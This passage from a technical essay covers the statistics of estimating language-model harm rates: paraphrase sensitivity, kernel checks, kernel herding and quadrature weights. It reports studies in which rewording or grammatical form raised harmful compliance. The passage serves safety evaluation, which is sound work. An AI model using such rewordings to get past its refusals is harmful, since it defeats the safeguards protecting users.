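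### How much rewording changes the outcome

Any sensible kernel based on meaning gives paraphrases a high similarity, so they are a good place to look for similar prompts with different outcomes. *RefusalBench* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks showing that rewording affects refusals. In one, minimal changes to a prompt flipped the model's decision, and in the other, 20 kinds of linguistic change substantially altered refusal rates. More recent work allows a rough estimate of how closely the outcomes of paraphrases agree.

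*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured harm probabilities prompt by prompt. The study tested five models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, none of which used tricks to get past a model's safeguards. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model was sampled 10,000 times per request at a temperature of 1, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. The figure rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. Therefore, q(x) is small but above zero for many requests that look safe in a single test.

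They then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused for four requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. Many of the probabilities were too small to measure by plain repeated sampling, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew responses from a less safe version of the model being tested and weighted each response by its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the less safe one. On the original requests, these estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples.

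Paraphrasing shifted the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original to 0.0015 for the most harmful paraphrase. For another request, to Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0.0002 to 0.45. Angell and colleagues checked this by plain sampling on 100 of the requests, with 100 responses each. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully at least once to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most harmful paraphrases. The figures were 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 5% and 31% for Phi-4.

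These results are weaker evidence against a kernel than they first appear. Phi-4's probability changes by a factor of 300 million, but the absolute difference is only 0.0015. At a similarity of 0.95, fitting that difference requires a squared norm of about 0.00002. Fitting the change for Qwen2.5 requires a squared norm of 2.0, which is substantial. The comparisons also use the worst of 25 paraphrases, which differs from the original far more than a typical one does.

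No kernel can reduce the variance much when every prompt has a small harm probability. If no prompt has a harm probability above 0.01, the average of q² is at most 0.01 × p, so differences between prompts account for at most about 1% of the variance of a single verdict. The rest is response noise, which the choice of kernel doesn't affect.

Angell and colleagues also found that paraphrases were predictable as a group. They split the 7,725 paraphrases at random and used the estimates for 30% of them to predict how often the highest harm probability among several new paraphrases would exceed a given threshold. The predictions matched the other 70% well. Both parts included paraphrases of the same requests, so the split did not test predictions on new topics. The method requires only that both parts be random draws from the same set, not that similar paraphrases have similar harm probabilities.

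The norm depends on how often two wordings lead to different verdicts. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tested five models at a temperature of zero on 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings. Average rates of unsafe compliance differed little between wordings, from 8% to 13% across the five models. But between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, received a safe verdict in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. Repeating the original wording five times produced no new unsafe verdicts in the two models checked, so the wording had caused the changes in those models.

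The paper gives full counts for one model and one of the rewordings. Of the 370 requests, 28 received an unsafe verdict in the original wording and 50 in the new one. Two changed from unsafe to safe and 24 from safe to unsafe, so 26 verdicts (7.0%) differed. If the verdicts on the two wordings had been unrelated, about 19% would have differed. The counts give a correlation of 0.66 between the verdicts. Across all 20 combinations of model and rewording, the median number of changed verdicts was also 26, with a range from 6 to 64.

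Harm follows meaning to a considerable extent, since two wordings of one request give the same result much more often than two unrelated requests do. But if the kernel is interpreted as a Gaussian process covariance, where k(x, y) is the covariance of the function's values at x and y, a similarity of 0.95 implies an expected correlation of 0.95, and 0.66 is well below that.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 harmful requests in eight grammatical forms with the same meaning and sampled ten responses to each prompt from 16 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They measured the share of requests with which each model complied at least once in ten tries. This share was between 15 and 71 percentage points higher for the worst form than for the original, depending on the model. Using ten tries magnifies the difference, because a harm probability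 of 0.01 per response gives a 10% chance of at least one harmful response in ten, and a probability of 0.1 gives a 65% chance.

Klerings and colleagues also tested, in several of the models, whether a simple classifier could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activity. It was about 70% accurate for every form of request, although the rate of compliance varied greatly. Even a kernel that perfectly captured a request's meaning would therefore miss part of what determines the response.

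The same form was the worst for all 16 models, so an evaluator could build grammatical form into the kernel. One way is to multiply a kernel on embeddings by another that equals 1 for prompts of the same form and, say, 0.7 for prompts of different forms. The product is still positive definite. Doing the same for the five wordings would not have helped much, because none was consistently the most dangerous. Only 6 of the 20 changes in the average rate were statistically significant, and 5 of those were decreases. Most of the changes were specific to one request in one wording, and no general feature of the wording would predict them.

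*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports more stable behaviour in dilemmas where a model must choose whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase 285 prompts under strict rules to preserve every fact and the order of the options, and kept 262 after checks. Across four models, they found no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living being first. However, this measure is an average, and averages also barely moved in the study of five wordings. An average can stay the same while verdicts on individual prompts change in both directions.

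An evaluator who expects wording to matter can allow for it by mixing the kernel with one under which each prompt resembles only itself:

k′(x, y) = (1 − s) k(x, y) + s if x and y are the same prompt, and (1 − s) k(x, y) otherwise.

Kanagawa and colleagues use a similar addition to account for noise in regression. With s = 0.3, a similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.67, close to the correlation found above, and the squared norm that opposite outcomes force falls from 10.3 to 1.8. The squared MMD of n distinct prompts becomes

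MMD′² = (1 − s) MMD² + s (1/n − 1/N).

The last term is the same for every choice of n prompts. It represents variation specific to individual wordings, and careful selection reduces it no faster than random sampling does.

### Testing the kernel on a pilot

An evaluator can check a kernel with a pilot, a small preliminary test on randomly drawn prompts. The same judge should label every response in the pilot, using the same instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of a judge's instructions, with the judge model held fixed. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of that variation came from simply rewording the instructions. If the instructions changed partway through a pilot, prompts could appear to differ only because their responses were judged differently.

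A natural check is whether neighbours agree. The evaluator draws prompts at random, pairs each with its nearest neighbour in the pool, and counts how many pairs receive different verdicts. For verdicts of 0 or 1, the expected share is

D = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between neighbours' verdicts, provided that both halves of the pairs have the same harm rate. Unrelated prompts have ρ = 0, so at a harm rate of 5% their verdicts differ 9.5% of the time. This is the rate to beat. Agreement on 90.5% of pairs may look impressive, but a kernel that assigned similarities at random would achieve it too.

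If responses are partly random, even a perfect kernel cannot realistically reduce D below the share of prompts that receive different verdicts when the evaluator runs them twice. If that share is 4.75% and neighbours differ 7% of the time, then neighbours share (9.5 − 7)/(9.5 − 4.75), or about 53%, of the variation between prompts. The pairs should also be about as far apart as untested prompts will be from tested ones in the final evaluation. If the evaluator plans to test 100 prompts from a pool of 10,000, most prompts will be much further from any tested prompt than from their nearest neighbour in the pool, so a pilot on nearest neighbours will give too favourable a result.

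Paraphrases provide a second check, which doesn't require near-duplicates in the pool. The evaluator rewrites each pilot prompt, confirms that the meaning is unchanged, and compares the verdicts on the two versions. Confirming the meaning matters because, in the study of five wordings, a judge found that 82% to 94% of rewritten requests preserved the original intent, depending on the rewriting method. The evaluator should compare the flip rate with the rate for repeated runs of one prompt, then compare the resulting correlation with the similarity that the kernel assigns to the two versions. If the correlation is much lower than the similarity, the evaluator can reduce the bandwidth or increase s.

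The total number of flips is the relevant measure. A test for a change in the average rate, such as McNemar's test, compares flips towards harm with flips away from it. It detects no change when 13 prompts flip each way, even though 26 flips would be a problem for the kernel. Such tests also miss many real changes in the average. With 26 flips, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the flips split about 78% to 22% or more unevenly.

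A third check uses the kernel to predict verdicts. The evaluator leaves out a fifth of the pilot prompts and predicts their verdicts from the rest with kernel regression,

ŷ(x) = ȳ + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − ȳ),

where y lists the verdicts on the remaining prompts, ȳ is their average, k(x) lists the similarities of x to them, K holds their similarities to each other, and σ² allows for response noise. After doing this for each fifth in turn, the evaluator calculates the share of variance predicted,

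R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

An R² of zero means that the kernel predicts no better than the average does, and a negative value means that it predicts worse. R² cannot be expected to exceed the share of variance that lies between prompts, which is 0.5 if half the variance is response noise. When the pilot is about as large as the planned test, R² also roughly indicates how many prompts the kernel could save. Removing a share R² of the variance is equivalent to testing 1/(1 − R²) times as many random prompts, so an R² of 0.2 is equivalent to about 25% more prompts. Evaluators can also use R² to choose between kernels and bandwidths, but they should then measure it again for the chosen one on fresh prompts, because the best of many candidates will look better than it is.

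The error inequality requires an upper limit on the kernel norm, and none of these checks gives one. Even exact harm probabilities on pilot prompts give only a lower limit, because every further prompt can reveal a new conflict. Suppose a pilot on the eight-prompt pool tests one prompt from each cluster and finds that only the one from B is harmful. The smallest norm compatible with this result is 1. The true norm could be 1.05 if the untested B prompt is also harmful, or 2.36 if the untested C prompt is harmful instead.

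Researchers who design optimisation methods that must avoid unsafe inputs have the same problem. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reviews the known ways of expressing the norm and finds none that turns realistic knowledge about a function into an upper limit on its norm. In one experiment, a method meant to fail in at most 1% of runs never failed in 10,000 runs with the true norm, but failed in 1,338 when the norm was set too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) cites earlier findings that a function fitted to data has a smaller norm than the true function, so using the fitted norm would understate the possible error. Single verdicts cause the opposite problem, because response noise looks like conflict between prompts and inflates the norm of any function that fits the verdicts exactly.

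### When the pilot contains almost no harm

At a harm rate of 0.1%, a pilot of 100 random prompts has about a 90% chance of producing no harm at all. If that happens, neighbouring prompts always have the same outcome and paraphrasing never changes it, whatever the kernel. A kernel that only counts the vowels in each prompt would then pass the first two checks as well as the best embedding model. R² would be undefined, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

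With only one harmful verdict, the pilot can show that a harmful prompt has a harmless neighbour, but not that harmful prompts lie close together. When the evaluator leaves out the harmful prompt and predicts its verdict from the others, all the remaining verdicts are zero, so the regression wrongly predicts zero under any kernel.

The main evidence that harm follows similarity is pairs of neighbours in which both prompts are harmful. If neighbours' verdicts have correlation ρ, the probability that both are harmful is p² + ρp(1 − p). The table shows the chance that a pilot of 50 neighbour pairs contains at least one such pair when ρ is 0.66 (as in the calculation above) and when it is zero.

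| Harm rate | Expected harmful verdicts | Correlation 0.66 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 82% | 12% |
| 1% | 1 | 28% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.005% |

At a harm rate of 1%, one pair of harmful neighbours would be strong evidence for the kernel. But even when the correlation is 0.66, 72% of pilots would contain no such pair, and their results would look much like those from a useless kernel.

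Even at 5%, a pilot of this size gives only a crude answer. Suppose neighbours' verdicts differ 7% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the evaluator tests 200 pairs, or 400 prompts. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.07 × 0.93/200), or 1.8 points, so a 95% interval would typically run from about 3.5% to 10.5%. This includes both 4.75%, the value for a perfect kernel, and 9.5%, the value for a useless one. An evaluator who can test only a few hundred prompts would use them all without finding out whether to trust the kernel.

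Getting about ten harmful verdicts takes 200 random prompts at a harm rate of 5%, 1,000 at 1% and 10,000 at 0.1%. The checks are therefore practical mainly for pools of dangerous requests, where harm is fairly common. In the study of five wordings, the 370 requests in their original wording produced between 20 and 70 unsafe verdicts, depending on the model, which is enough to be informative.

For rarer harms, the evaluator needs more than a yes or no from each prompt. Grading responses on a scale may reveal differences among those that all count as harmless, although similar grades do not guarantee similar rates of serious harm. A developer with access to the model's weights can use the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues, which estimated harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The pilot then compares the harm probabilities of neighbouring prompts directly,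 using several hundred responses per prompt.

The alternative that takes the least work is to run the checks on an earlier model's results, if that model produced enough harm. This assumes that the new model's harm follows similarity in the same way, and training can change that. When Klerings and colleagues trained a model on requests in more varied grammatical forms, its compliance rate on the worst form fell from 85% to 8%. A kernel that included grammatical form because of the old model's results would have given that feature far too much weight for the new model.

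## Selecting prompts by kernel herding

Once an evaluator has chosen a kernel, the best set of n prompts to test is the one with the lowest MMD. Checking every set is impossible, since a pool of 1,000 prompts contains about 6 × 10¹³⁹ different sets of 100. Kernel herding instead builds a set one prompt at a time, without removing any it has already chosen.

### The selection rule

Suppose the evaluator has already picked T prompts, x₁ to x_T. The rule of Chen and colleagues is to pick next the prompt x with the highest score

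μ(x) − (1/(T + 1)) Σ k(x, xₜ), summed over the T picked prompts,

where μ(x) is the average similarity of x to the whole pool. As in the formula for the MMD, one term rewards typical prompts and the other penalises repetition. On a pool of N prompts, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute μ(x) for every prompt in the pool, and start a running total s(x) at zero for each.
2. Pick the prompt with the highest value of μ(x) − s(x)/(T + 1), where T is the number picked so far.
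3. Add to every s(x) the similarity between x and the prompt just picked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n prompts.

The rule comes from the formula for the MMD. If we add x to the T picked prompts and collect the terms of the new squared MMD that depend on x, we get

−(2/(T + 1)) × [μ(x) − (1/(T + 1)) Σ k(x, xₜ) − k(x, x)/(2(T + 1))].

If every prompt has the same similarity to itself, as with Gaussian and Matérn kernels, the last term in the brackets is the same for all prompts, and the prompt with the highest score is the one that gives the lowest MMD at that step. With score features, a prompt's similarity to itself is the variance of earlier models' results on it, which can differ between prompts, so an evaluator who uses them should keep the last term. Prompts on which no earlier model failed have features that are all zero, so they score zero at every step. Herding therefore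 picks one of them only when no other prompt has a positive score, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Herding the eight-prompt pool

The table shows each step of herding on the eight-prompt pool, which has four prompts in cluster A and two each in B and C. For each step, it lists the highest score in each cluster. Ties go to the prompt listed first. The last two columns give the MMD of the herded set and the root mean square MMD of a random set of the same size, drawn without replacement.

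| Pick | Best score in A | Best score in B | Best score in C | Picked from | MMD, herding | MMD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.225 | A | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.225 | B | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.158 | −0.042 | 0.225 | C | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.025 | A | 0.158 | 0.31 |

After the first pick, the scores of the other prompts in A drop by 0.8/2 = 0.4, which puts them behind B and C. By the fourth pick, the penalty has shrunk to 0.8/4 = 0.2, and A is ahead again. The four picks are two prompts from A and one each from B and C, the same proportional set as in the earlier example. A random set would need six or seven prompts to match its MMD of 0.158.

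The random column comes from a formula that works for any pool in which each prompt has similarity 1 to itself. The average squared MMD of n random prompts is

(1 − a)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1),

where a is the average similarity within the pool, here 0.325.

If herding continues, it picks from A, B, C and then A again, which completes the pool. The MMD rises slightly at the fifth pick, to 0.164, because five prompts cannot match the proportions of the clusters as well as four can. Even so, every set herding builds has the lowest MMD possible for its size.

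Picking greedily doesn't always work this well. Chen and colleagues point out that each pick is the best one given the earlier picks, but the whole set may not be the best possible. For example, in a pool of three prompts, the middle prompt might have similarity 0.6 to each of the two end prompts, which have similarity 0.1 to each other. Herding picks the middle prompt first, because it is the most typical, and then adds an end prompt, for an MMD of 0.35. The two end prompts together have an MMD of only 0.20. Two prompts drawn at random have a root mean square MMD of 0.31, so herding does slightly worse than random sampling here.

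The rule can also pick the same prompt twice. If the similarities in this example were 0.65 and 0 instead of 0.6 and 0.1, the second pick would be the middle prompt again. A repeat is usually less useful than a new prompt, so most evaluators would exclude prompts they have already picked. However, the proofs below assume that every prompt stays available.

### Dense and rare kinds of prompt

Herding takes several prompts from any dense cluster. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, treat this as a fault because they are choosing images to label for training a classifier, and once one image in a cluster has a label, further labels from that cluster improve the classifier little. In their illustration, 80% of the points belong to one cluster and 20% to another. Herding takes its first two points from the larger cluster, while their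 method, MaxHerding, takes one from each.

A harm rate depends on how common each kind of prompt is. If an evaluator tested one prompt from each of those clusters and took a plain average, the smaller cluster would count for half the estimate instead of a fifth. Picking more prompts from the larger cluster keeps the plain average representative.

Herding also spaces out its picks from rare kinds of prompt. Suppose 1% of a pool is of a rare kind, and the kernel gives similarity 1 to prompts of the same kind and 0 to prompts of different kinds. Herding picks its first rare prompt at about the 50th pick and its second at about the 150th, so a set of 100 contains exactly one. A random set of 100 contains none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. If the model behaves harmfully on every rare prompt and on no others, the herded set gives the correct rate of 1%. This requires a kernel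 that distinguishes the rare kind from the rest.

### What selection costs

Selecting the prompts requires no responses from the model under test, so the evaluator can finish it before that model is available and use the same list for several models. Herding picks the prompts in order, so the first 100 of a list of 300 are the same 100 it would have picked if the evaluator had wanted only 100. An evaluator who runs out of time can therefore stop partway down the list and still have a herded set.

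Most of the computation goes into the averages μ(x), which require the similarity of every pair of prompts, or about 50 million pairs for a pool of 10,000. The evaluator can compute the similarities for one prompt at a time and keep only their average. This avoids storing all the similarities, which as four-byte numbers would take 400 megabytes for a pool of 10,000 and 40 gigabytes for one of 100,000. Once the averages are computed, each pick requires N new similarities, so picking 300 prompts from 10,000 requires another 3 million.

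Grünewälder (2022), in *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)*, considers the initial computation, which grows with N², too demanding for very large datasets. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) describes one remedy, which is to estimate each μ(x) instead of computing it exactly. With a million prompts, the evaluator could compare each one with a random 10,000 of them. The selected prompts would then represent those 10,000, whose MMD from the full pool is typically at most 1/√10,000 = 0.01, compared with up to 0.058 for 300 random prompts.

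### Why the error might fall as 1/n

Chen and colleagues prove that, under a condition explained below, the MMD of a herded set shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that of a random set in proportion to 1/√n. They conclude that matching n herded samples takes on the order of n² random ones, though they concede that this is a little optimistic in practice. If the relationship held exactly, 300 herded prompts would match 90,000 random ones.

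The proof follows the gap between the picked set and the pool. Let φ(x) be the similarity profile of prompt x, and let R be the largest length of any profile, which is 1 when every prompt has similarity 1 to itself. After T picks, define the shortfall

w_T = Tμ − Σ φ(xₜ).

The MMD is the length of this vector divided by T. If the shortfall never grows beyond some fixed length, the MMD must therefore fall as 1/T. (This version starts the shortfall at zero, which amounts to dividing the penalty by T instead of T + 1. It makes the algebra simpler and leaves the first four picks in the eight-prompt pool unchanged if we again start with A.)

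1. Herding picks the prompt whose profile has the largest inner product with w_T, that is, the one that reaches furthest in the direction of the shortfall.
2. The pick changes the shortfall to w_T − c, where c = φ(x) − μ for the picked prompt x. Its squared length becomes ‖w_T‖² − 2⟨w_T, c⟩ + ‖c‖².
3. Consider the convex hull of the profiles, which contains every point that we can reach by averaging them with weights that are at least zero and sum to 1. Suppose that μ lies inside it with a margin d, so that we can move a distance d from μ in any direction the hull extends without leaving it. The point at distance d from μ in the direction of w_T is then an average of profiles, so at least one profile reaches that far or further. This gives ⟨w_T, c⟩ ≥ d‖w_T‖.
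4. Since c is at most 2R long, the new squared length is at most ‖w_T‖² − 2d‖w_T‖ + 4R². Whenever the shortfall is longer than 2R²/d, the next pick shortens it. When it is shorter, one pick cannot take it past that limit.
5. The shortfall is therefore never longer than 2R²/d, and dividing by n gives

MMD ≤ 2R²/(dn).

The proof depends on the margin in step 3, which guarantees that some prompt can efficiently correct a large shortfall in any direction. Without the margin, we know only that the best prompt reaches at least as far in the direction of the shortfall as the average prompt, so ⟨w_T, c⟩ is at least zero. Each pick can then add up to 4R² to the squared length of the shortfall, and the bound becomes 2R/√n, which shrinks no faster than the error of a random sample.

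If all similarities lie between 0 and 1, the squared length of c is at most 2, and the bound without a margin improves to √(2/n). Phillips and Tai (2017) derive a guarantee of the same size for herding in *Improved Coresets for Kernel Density Estimates*. For 300 prompts, the bound is 0.082, which is still higher than the 0.058 or less that a random sample typically achieves.

### Herding as a Frank–Wolfe algorithm

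*On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms* (Bach, Lacoste-Julien and Obozinski, 2012) showed that the margin never exists for many of the most common kernels. Chen and colleagues had written that it exists whenever the kernel can distinguish different distributions and the distribution gives some probability to every part of the space from which herding picks.

Herding is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, also called the conditional gradient algorithm, which dates from 1956 and minimises a smooth convex function over a convex region. At each step, the algorithm replaces the function with a linear approximation, finds the corner of the region where this approximation is lowest, and moves part of the way towards that corner. For herding, the region is the convex hull of the profiles and the function is ½‖g − μ‖², half the squared distance from the current point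 g to the pool's mean μ. The minimum is at μ, and the aim is to get near it using only a few corners, each of which corresponds to a prompt.

If the algorithm moves a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way at step t + 1, the current point is the simple average of the corners visited so far, and the procedure is herding. Other fractions give the prompts unequal weights. Because herding is a Frank–Wolfe algorithm, results about how fast these algorithms converge apply to it. These results are usually stated for the squared distance, so a rate of 1/t corresponds to 1/√t for the MMD.

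Bach and colleagues showed that a margin exists under mild conditions when the kernel's function space has finitely many dimensions. But no margin exists if the kernel is continuous, the possible inputs form a closed and bounded region, and the function space has infinitely many dimensions. Gaussian and Matérn kernels on a continuous range of embeddings meet all three conditions.

The proof is by contradiction. An infinite-dimensional space contains infinitely many mutually orthogonal functions of norm 1. If there were a margin d > 0, each of these functions would have a value of at least d somewhere in the region. Because the kernel is continuous and the region is bounded, we could then choose a finite set of points such that every function has a value of at least d/2 at one of them. Infinitely many functions would therefore have a value of at least d/2 at the same point, and the sum of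 their squares there would be infinite. But at any point x, the squares of all these functions add up to at most k(x, x), which is finite.

The hull gets thinner in successive directions, so for any margin, however small, μ is within that margin of the edge in some direction.

### Results since 2012

Without the margin, the proof of the 1/n rate no longer applies, and herding can be slower. Grünewälder constructed a continuous kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, a distribution covering the whole interval and a starting point from which herding does not achieve the 1/n rate. In each new direction, herding can take one large step forwards but only tiny steps back. It takes the large steps one after another, and the shortfall grows without limit because the steps back are too small to correct it.

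In high dimensions, some pools are hard for every selection method to represent. In *Near-Optimal Coresets of Kernel Density Estimates*, Phillips and Tai (2018) studied how well a small set of points can reproduce the average similarities of a large one under Gaussian and Laplace kernels. (The Laplace kernel is the roughest of the common Matérn kernels.) When the points have at least as many dimensions as there are picks, some pools leave an error on the order of 1/√n for any choice of n points, even with optimised weights. The points in these pools are all equally far apart, so the picked points carry little information about the rest. Text embeddings commonly have several hundred dimensions or more, so an evaluator with a few hundred tests is in this range. But real prompts form clusters and may be much easier to represent than these pools.

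*Monte Carlo with kernel-based Gibbs measures* (Rouault, Bardenet and Maïda, 2024) still describes a rate faster than 1/√n for any variant of herding in infinite dimensions as an open problem. The paper replaces the greedy rule with a random draw of all n points at once that favors sets of points spread out according to the kernel. For independent points, the probability of a worst-case error larger than r falls roughly as exp(−αnr²) for some constant α. The paper's method replaces n in this expression with a number β that can grow faster than n, so large errors become much rarer. The result applies only to errors above a threshold that shrinks as 1/√n, so the rate does not improve.

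This method would be difficult to apply to prompts for two reasons. The theorem concerns points that can lie anywhere in a continuous space, but a prompt pool is a fixed list. There is also no exact way to draw from the distribution, so Rouault and colleagues approximated it in their experiments. The early results suggested that a faster rate is likely in typical cases.

Three papers from 2026 also give no general guarantee that herding converges faster than random sampling. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2026) uses herding to generate samples, but guarantees only a 1/√n rate because the margin condition fails for Gaussian kernels. *Convex-Geometric Error Bounds for Positive-Weight Kernel Quadrature* (Hayakawa, 2026) reviews the field and finds that general guarantees for herding have mostly stayed at the rate of random sampling. Its own faster bound applies to a random sample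 with unequal weights. *Frank-Wolfe Beyond 1/t Convergence* (Pokutta, 2026) proves that Frank–Wolfe algorithms eventually beat their standard rate on regions whose boundaries curve everywhere. This result does not cover herding from a finite pool, because the pool's convex hull has flat faces.

### The margin of a finite pool

An evaluator herds a finite pool of prompts, and the mean μ weights each profile by 1/N. Because every weight is positive, μ lies strictly inside the hull, at some margin from its boundary. The 1/n bound therefore holds for any finite pool, but it may be too large to be useful.

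The typical MMD of n independent random prompts is at most R/√n. The herding bound 2R²/(dn) is smaller than this only when

n > 4R²/d².

For example, a kernel might sort the pool into m equally large categories, giving two prompts similarity 1 if they share a category and 0 otherwise. The margin is then 1/√(m(m − 1)), so the bound becomes useful after 4m(m − 1) picks.

| Equal categories | Margin d | Picks before the bound beats random sampling |
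|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 24 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 288 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1,520 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 4 million |

With a budget of 300 prompts, the guarantee is useful for at most nine categories. Herding then takes prompts from each category in turn, which an evaluator could do without a kernel. The kernel also treats all prompts in a category as identical. If some of them produce harm and others don't, the harm probability lies outside the kernel's function space and the error inequality doesn't apply.

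The last row also describes a pool of 1,000 prompts under the identity kernel, where each prompt resembles only itself. For this kernel, d is 1/√(N(N − 1)), and the bound beats random sampling only after 4N(N − 1) picks, far more than the N prompts available. Herding gains nothing here, because all sets of n distinct prompts tie, as they do with a very small bandwidth. Herding with the identity kernel minimises the squared length of a vector of non-negative weights that sum to 1. This problem, which Pokutta cites, is the standard example of slow progress by a Frank–Wolfe algorithm.

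Gaussian and Matérn kernels do no better by this measure, however similar the prompts are. When the similarity table K has an inverse, as it does for these kernels on distinct embeddings, leaving any prompt x out of the average gives a point on the boundary of the hull, at distance ‖φ(x) − μ‖/(N − 1) from μ. For at least one prompt, ‖φ(x) − μ‖ is at most R, so d is at most R/(N − 1). The bound therefore cannot beat random sampling before 4(N − 1)² picks. For a pool of 1,000, that is again about 4 million picks, or about 250,000 with the tightest constants the proof allows.

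In the eight-prompt pool, d is 0.064. The bound for four picks is 7.8, about 50 times the actual MMD, and the bound would beat random sampling only after about 970 picks.

Two attempts to improve on this also fall short for ordinary pools. Grünewälder proves that d is at least λ/(2R), where λ is the smallest variance of the profiles in any direction in which they vary at all. Near-duplicates in the pool make λ tiny, because they differ from each other in a direction in which the other profiles hardly vary. Phillips and Tai report a bound by Harvey and Samadi that applies after the profiles are rescaled and falls, up to a constant, as √N × (log N)^2.5/n. This bound depends less on pool size, but it drops below 1/√n only when n exceeds N × (log N)⁵.

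### Observed performance

Herding often does much better than these guarantees. Chen and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel, for which no margin exists, on a two-dimensional distribution made of 20 overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The reciprocal of the MMD rose linearly with the number of picks, which means the MMD fell at about 1/n. They also estimated the averages of four functions over a five-dimensional distribution with 100 such clusters. For all four, the errors were much smaller than with random sampling and fell at close to 1/n.

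Bach and colleagues found the same in one dimension. For one kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, with all points equally likely, herding matched the best possible rate, but they could not explain why. Wirth, Kerdreux and Pokutta (2022), in *Acceleration of Frank-Wolfe Algorithms with Open-Loop Step-Sizes*, later analyzed the fast rate in that setting theoretically and called their analysis a partial answer.

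All of these experiments used smooth functions of one to five variables. They show that the lack of a proof is a poor reason to reject herding, but they are weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of embedding dimensions and verdicts of 0 or 1.

Both papers also tested herding on a finite sample that stood in for a distribution, as a pool of prompts does. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 points, and Bach and colleagues used 1,000. In each case, the herded set kept getting closer to the sample, but its error relative to the full distribution stopped falling once it reached the sample's own error, which corresponds to the pool error.

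An evaluator can check how well herding has represented a particular pool without a theorem, because the MMD of the chosen set is easy to compute and can be compared with the typical MMD of a random set, given by the earlier formula. Suppose a pool of 10,000 prompts has an average similarity of 0.2. The root mean square MMD of 200 random prompts is √(0.8/200 × 9,800/9,999), or about 0.063. If 200 herded prompts had an MMD of 0.04, they would represent the pool as well as about 480 random ones, as measured by this kernel.

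That number will be too high if the kernel overstates how alike the outcomes of similar prompts are. Under the mixed kernel described earlier, which allows for differences in wording, herding picks the same prompts if it never repeats one, but they are equivalent to fewer random prompts. With s = 0.3, 200 herded prompts are equivalent to about 320 random ones, and response noise reduces the advantage further.

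## Weighting the results by kernel quadrature

The evaluator can average the verdicts on the model's responses to the herded prompts, which counts each verdict equally. Kernel quadrature instead uses the kernel to compute a weight for each prompt, so that the weighted set matches the pool more closely. It needs no further responses from the model, and it works for any set of tested prompts, including a random sample.

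### The best weights for a fixed set of prompts

Suppose the evaluator has tested prompts x₁ to xₙ and estimates the harm rate by the weighted sum Σ wᵢ q(xᵢ). The error inequality still holds, with

MMD² = a − 2wᵀz + wᵀKw.

Here w lists the weights, z lists each tested prompt's average similarity to the pool, K contains the tested prompts' similarities to each other, and a is the average similarity within the pool. The best weights follow in three steps.

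1. At the minimum, the slope with respect to every weight is zero, so −2z + 2Kw = 0.
2. This gives Kw = z and, if K has an inverse, w = K⁻¹z.
3. Substituting these weights into the formula leaves MMD² = a − wᵀz.

Row i of Kw = z requires the tested prompts' weighted similarity to prompt xᵢ to equal the pool's average similarity to xᵢ. Karvonen, Kanagawa and Särkkä (2018) note in *On the Positivity and Magnitudes of Bayesian Quadrature Weights* that the weighted sum therefore gives the correct pool average for the function that measures similarity to each tested prompt.

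In the eight-prompt pool, herding picked two prompts from cluster A and one each from B and C. The two from A have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and an average similarity of 0.425 to the pool, so each gets a weight of 0.425/1.8 = 0.236. The prompts from B and C each get 0.225. The MMD falls only from 0.158 to 0.152, because herding had already balanced the set.

Weights help an unbalanced set much more. Suppose a random draw gives one prompt from A, both from B and one from C, and the model responds harmfully only to the prompts from B. The plain average is 50%, twice the true rate. The optimal weights are 0.425 for the prompt from A, 0.125 for each from B and 0.225 for the one from C, which gives an estimate of exactly 25%. Over all 70 possible sets of four, optimal weights halve the average squared MMD, from 0.096 to 0.048. An evaluator who has already tested a random sample can therefore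 get part of the benefit of herding by weighting the results, if the kernel is good.

### Where the missing weight goes

The weights for the four herded prompts sum to 0.92, so if all eight prompts in the pool produced harm, the estimate would be 92% rather than 100%. Huszár and Duvenaud found the same shrinkage in *Optimally-Weighted Herding is Bayesian Quadrature* (2012), where 100 optimal weights for a two-dimensional problem summed to 0.93.

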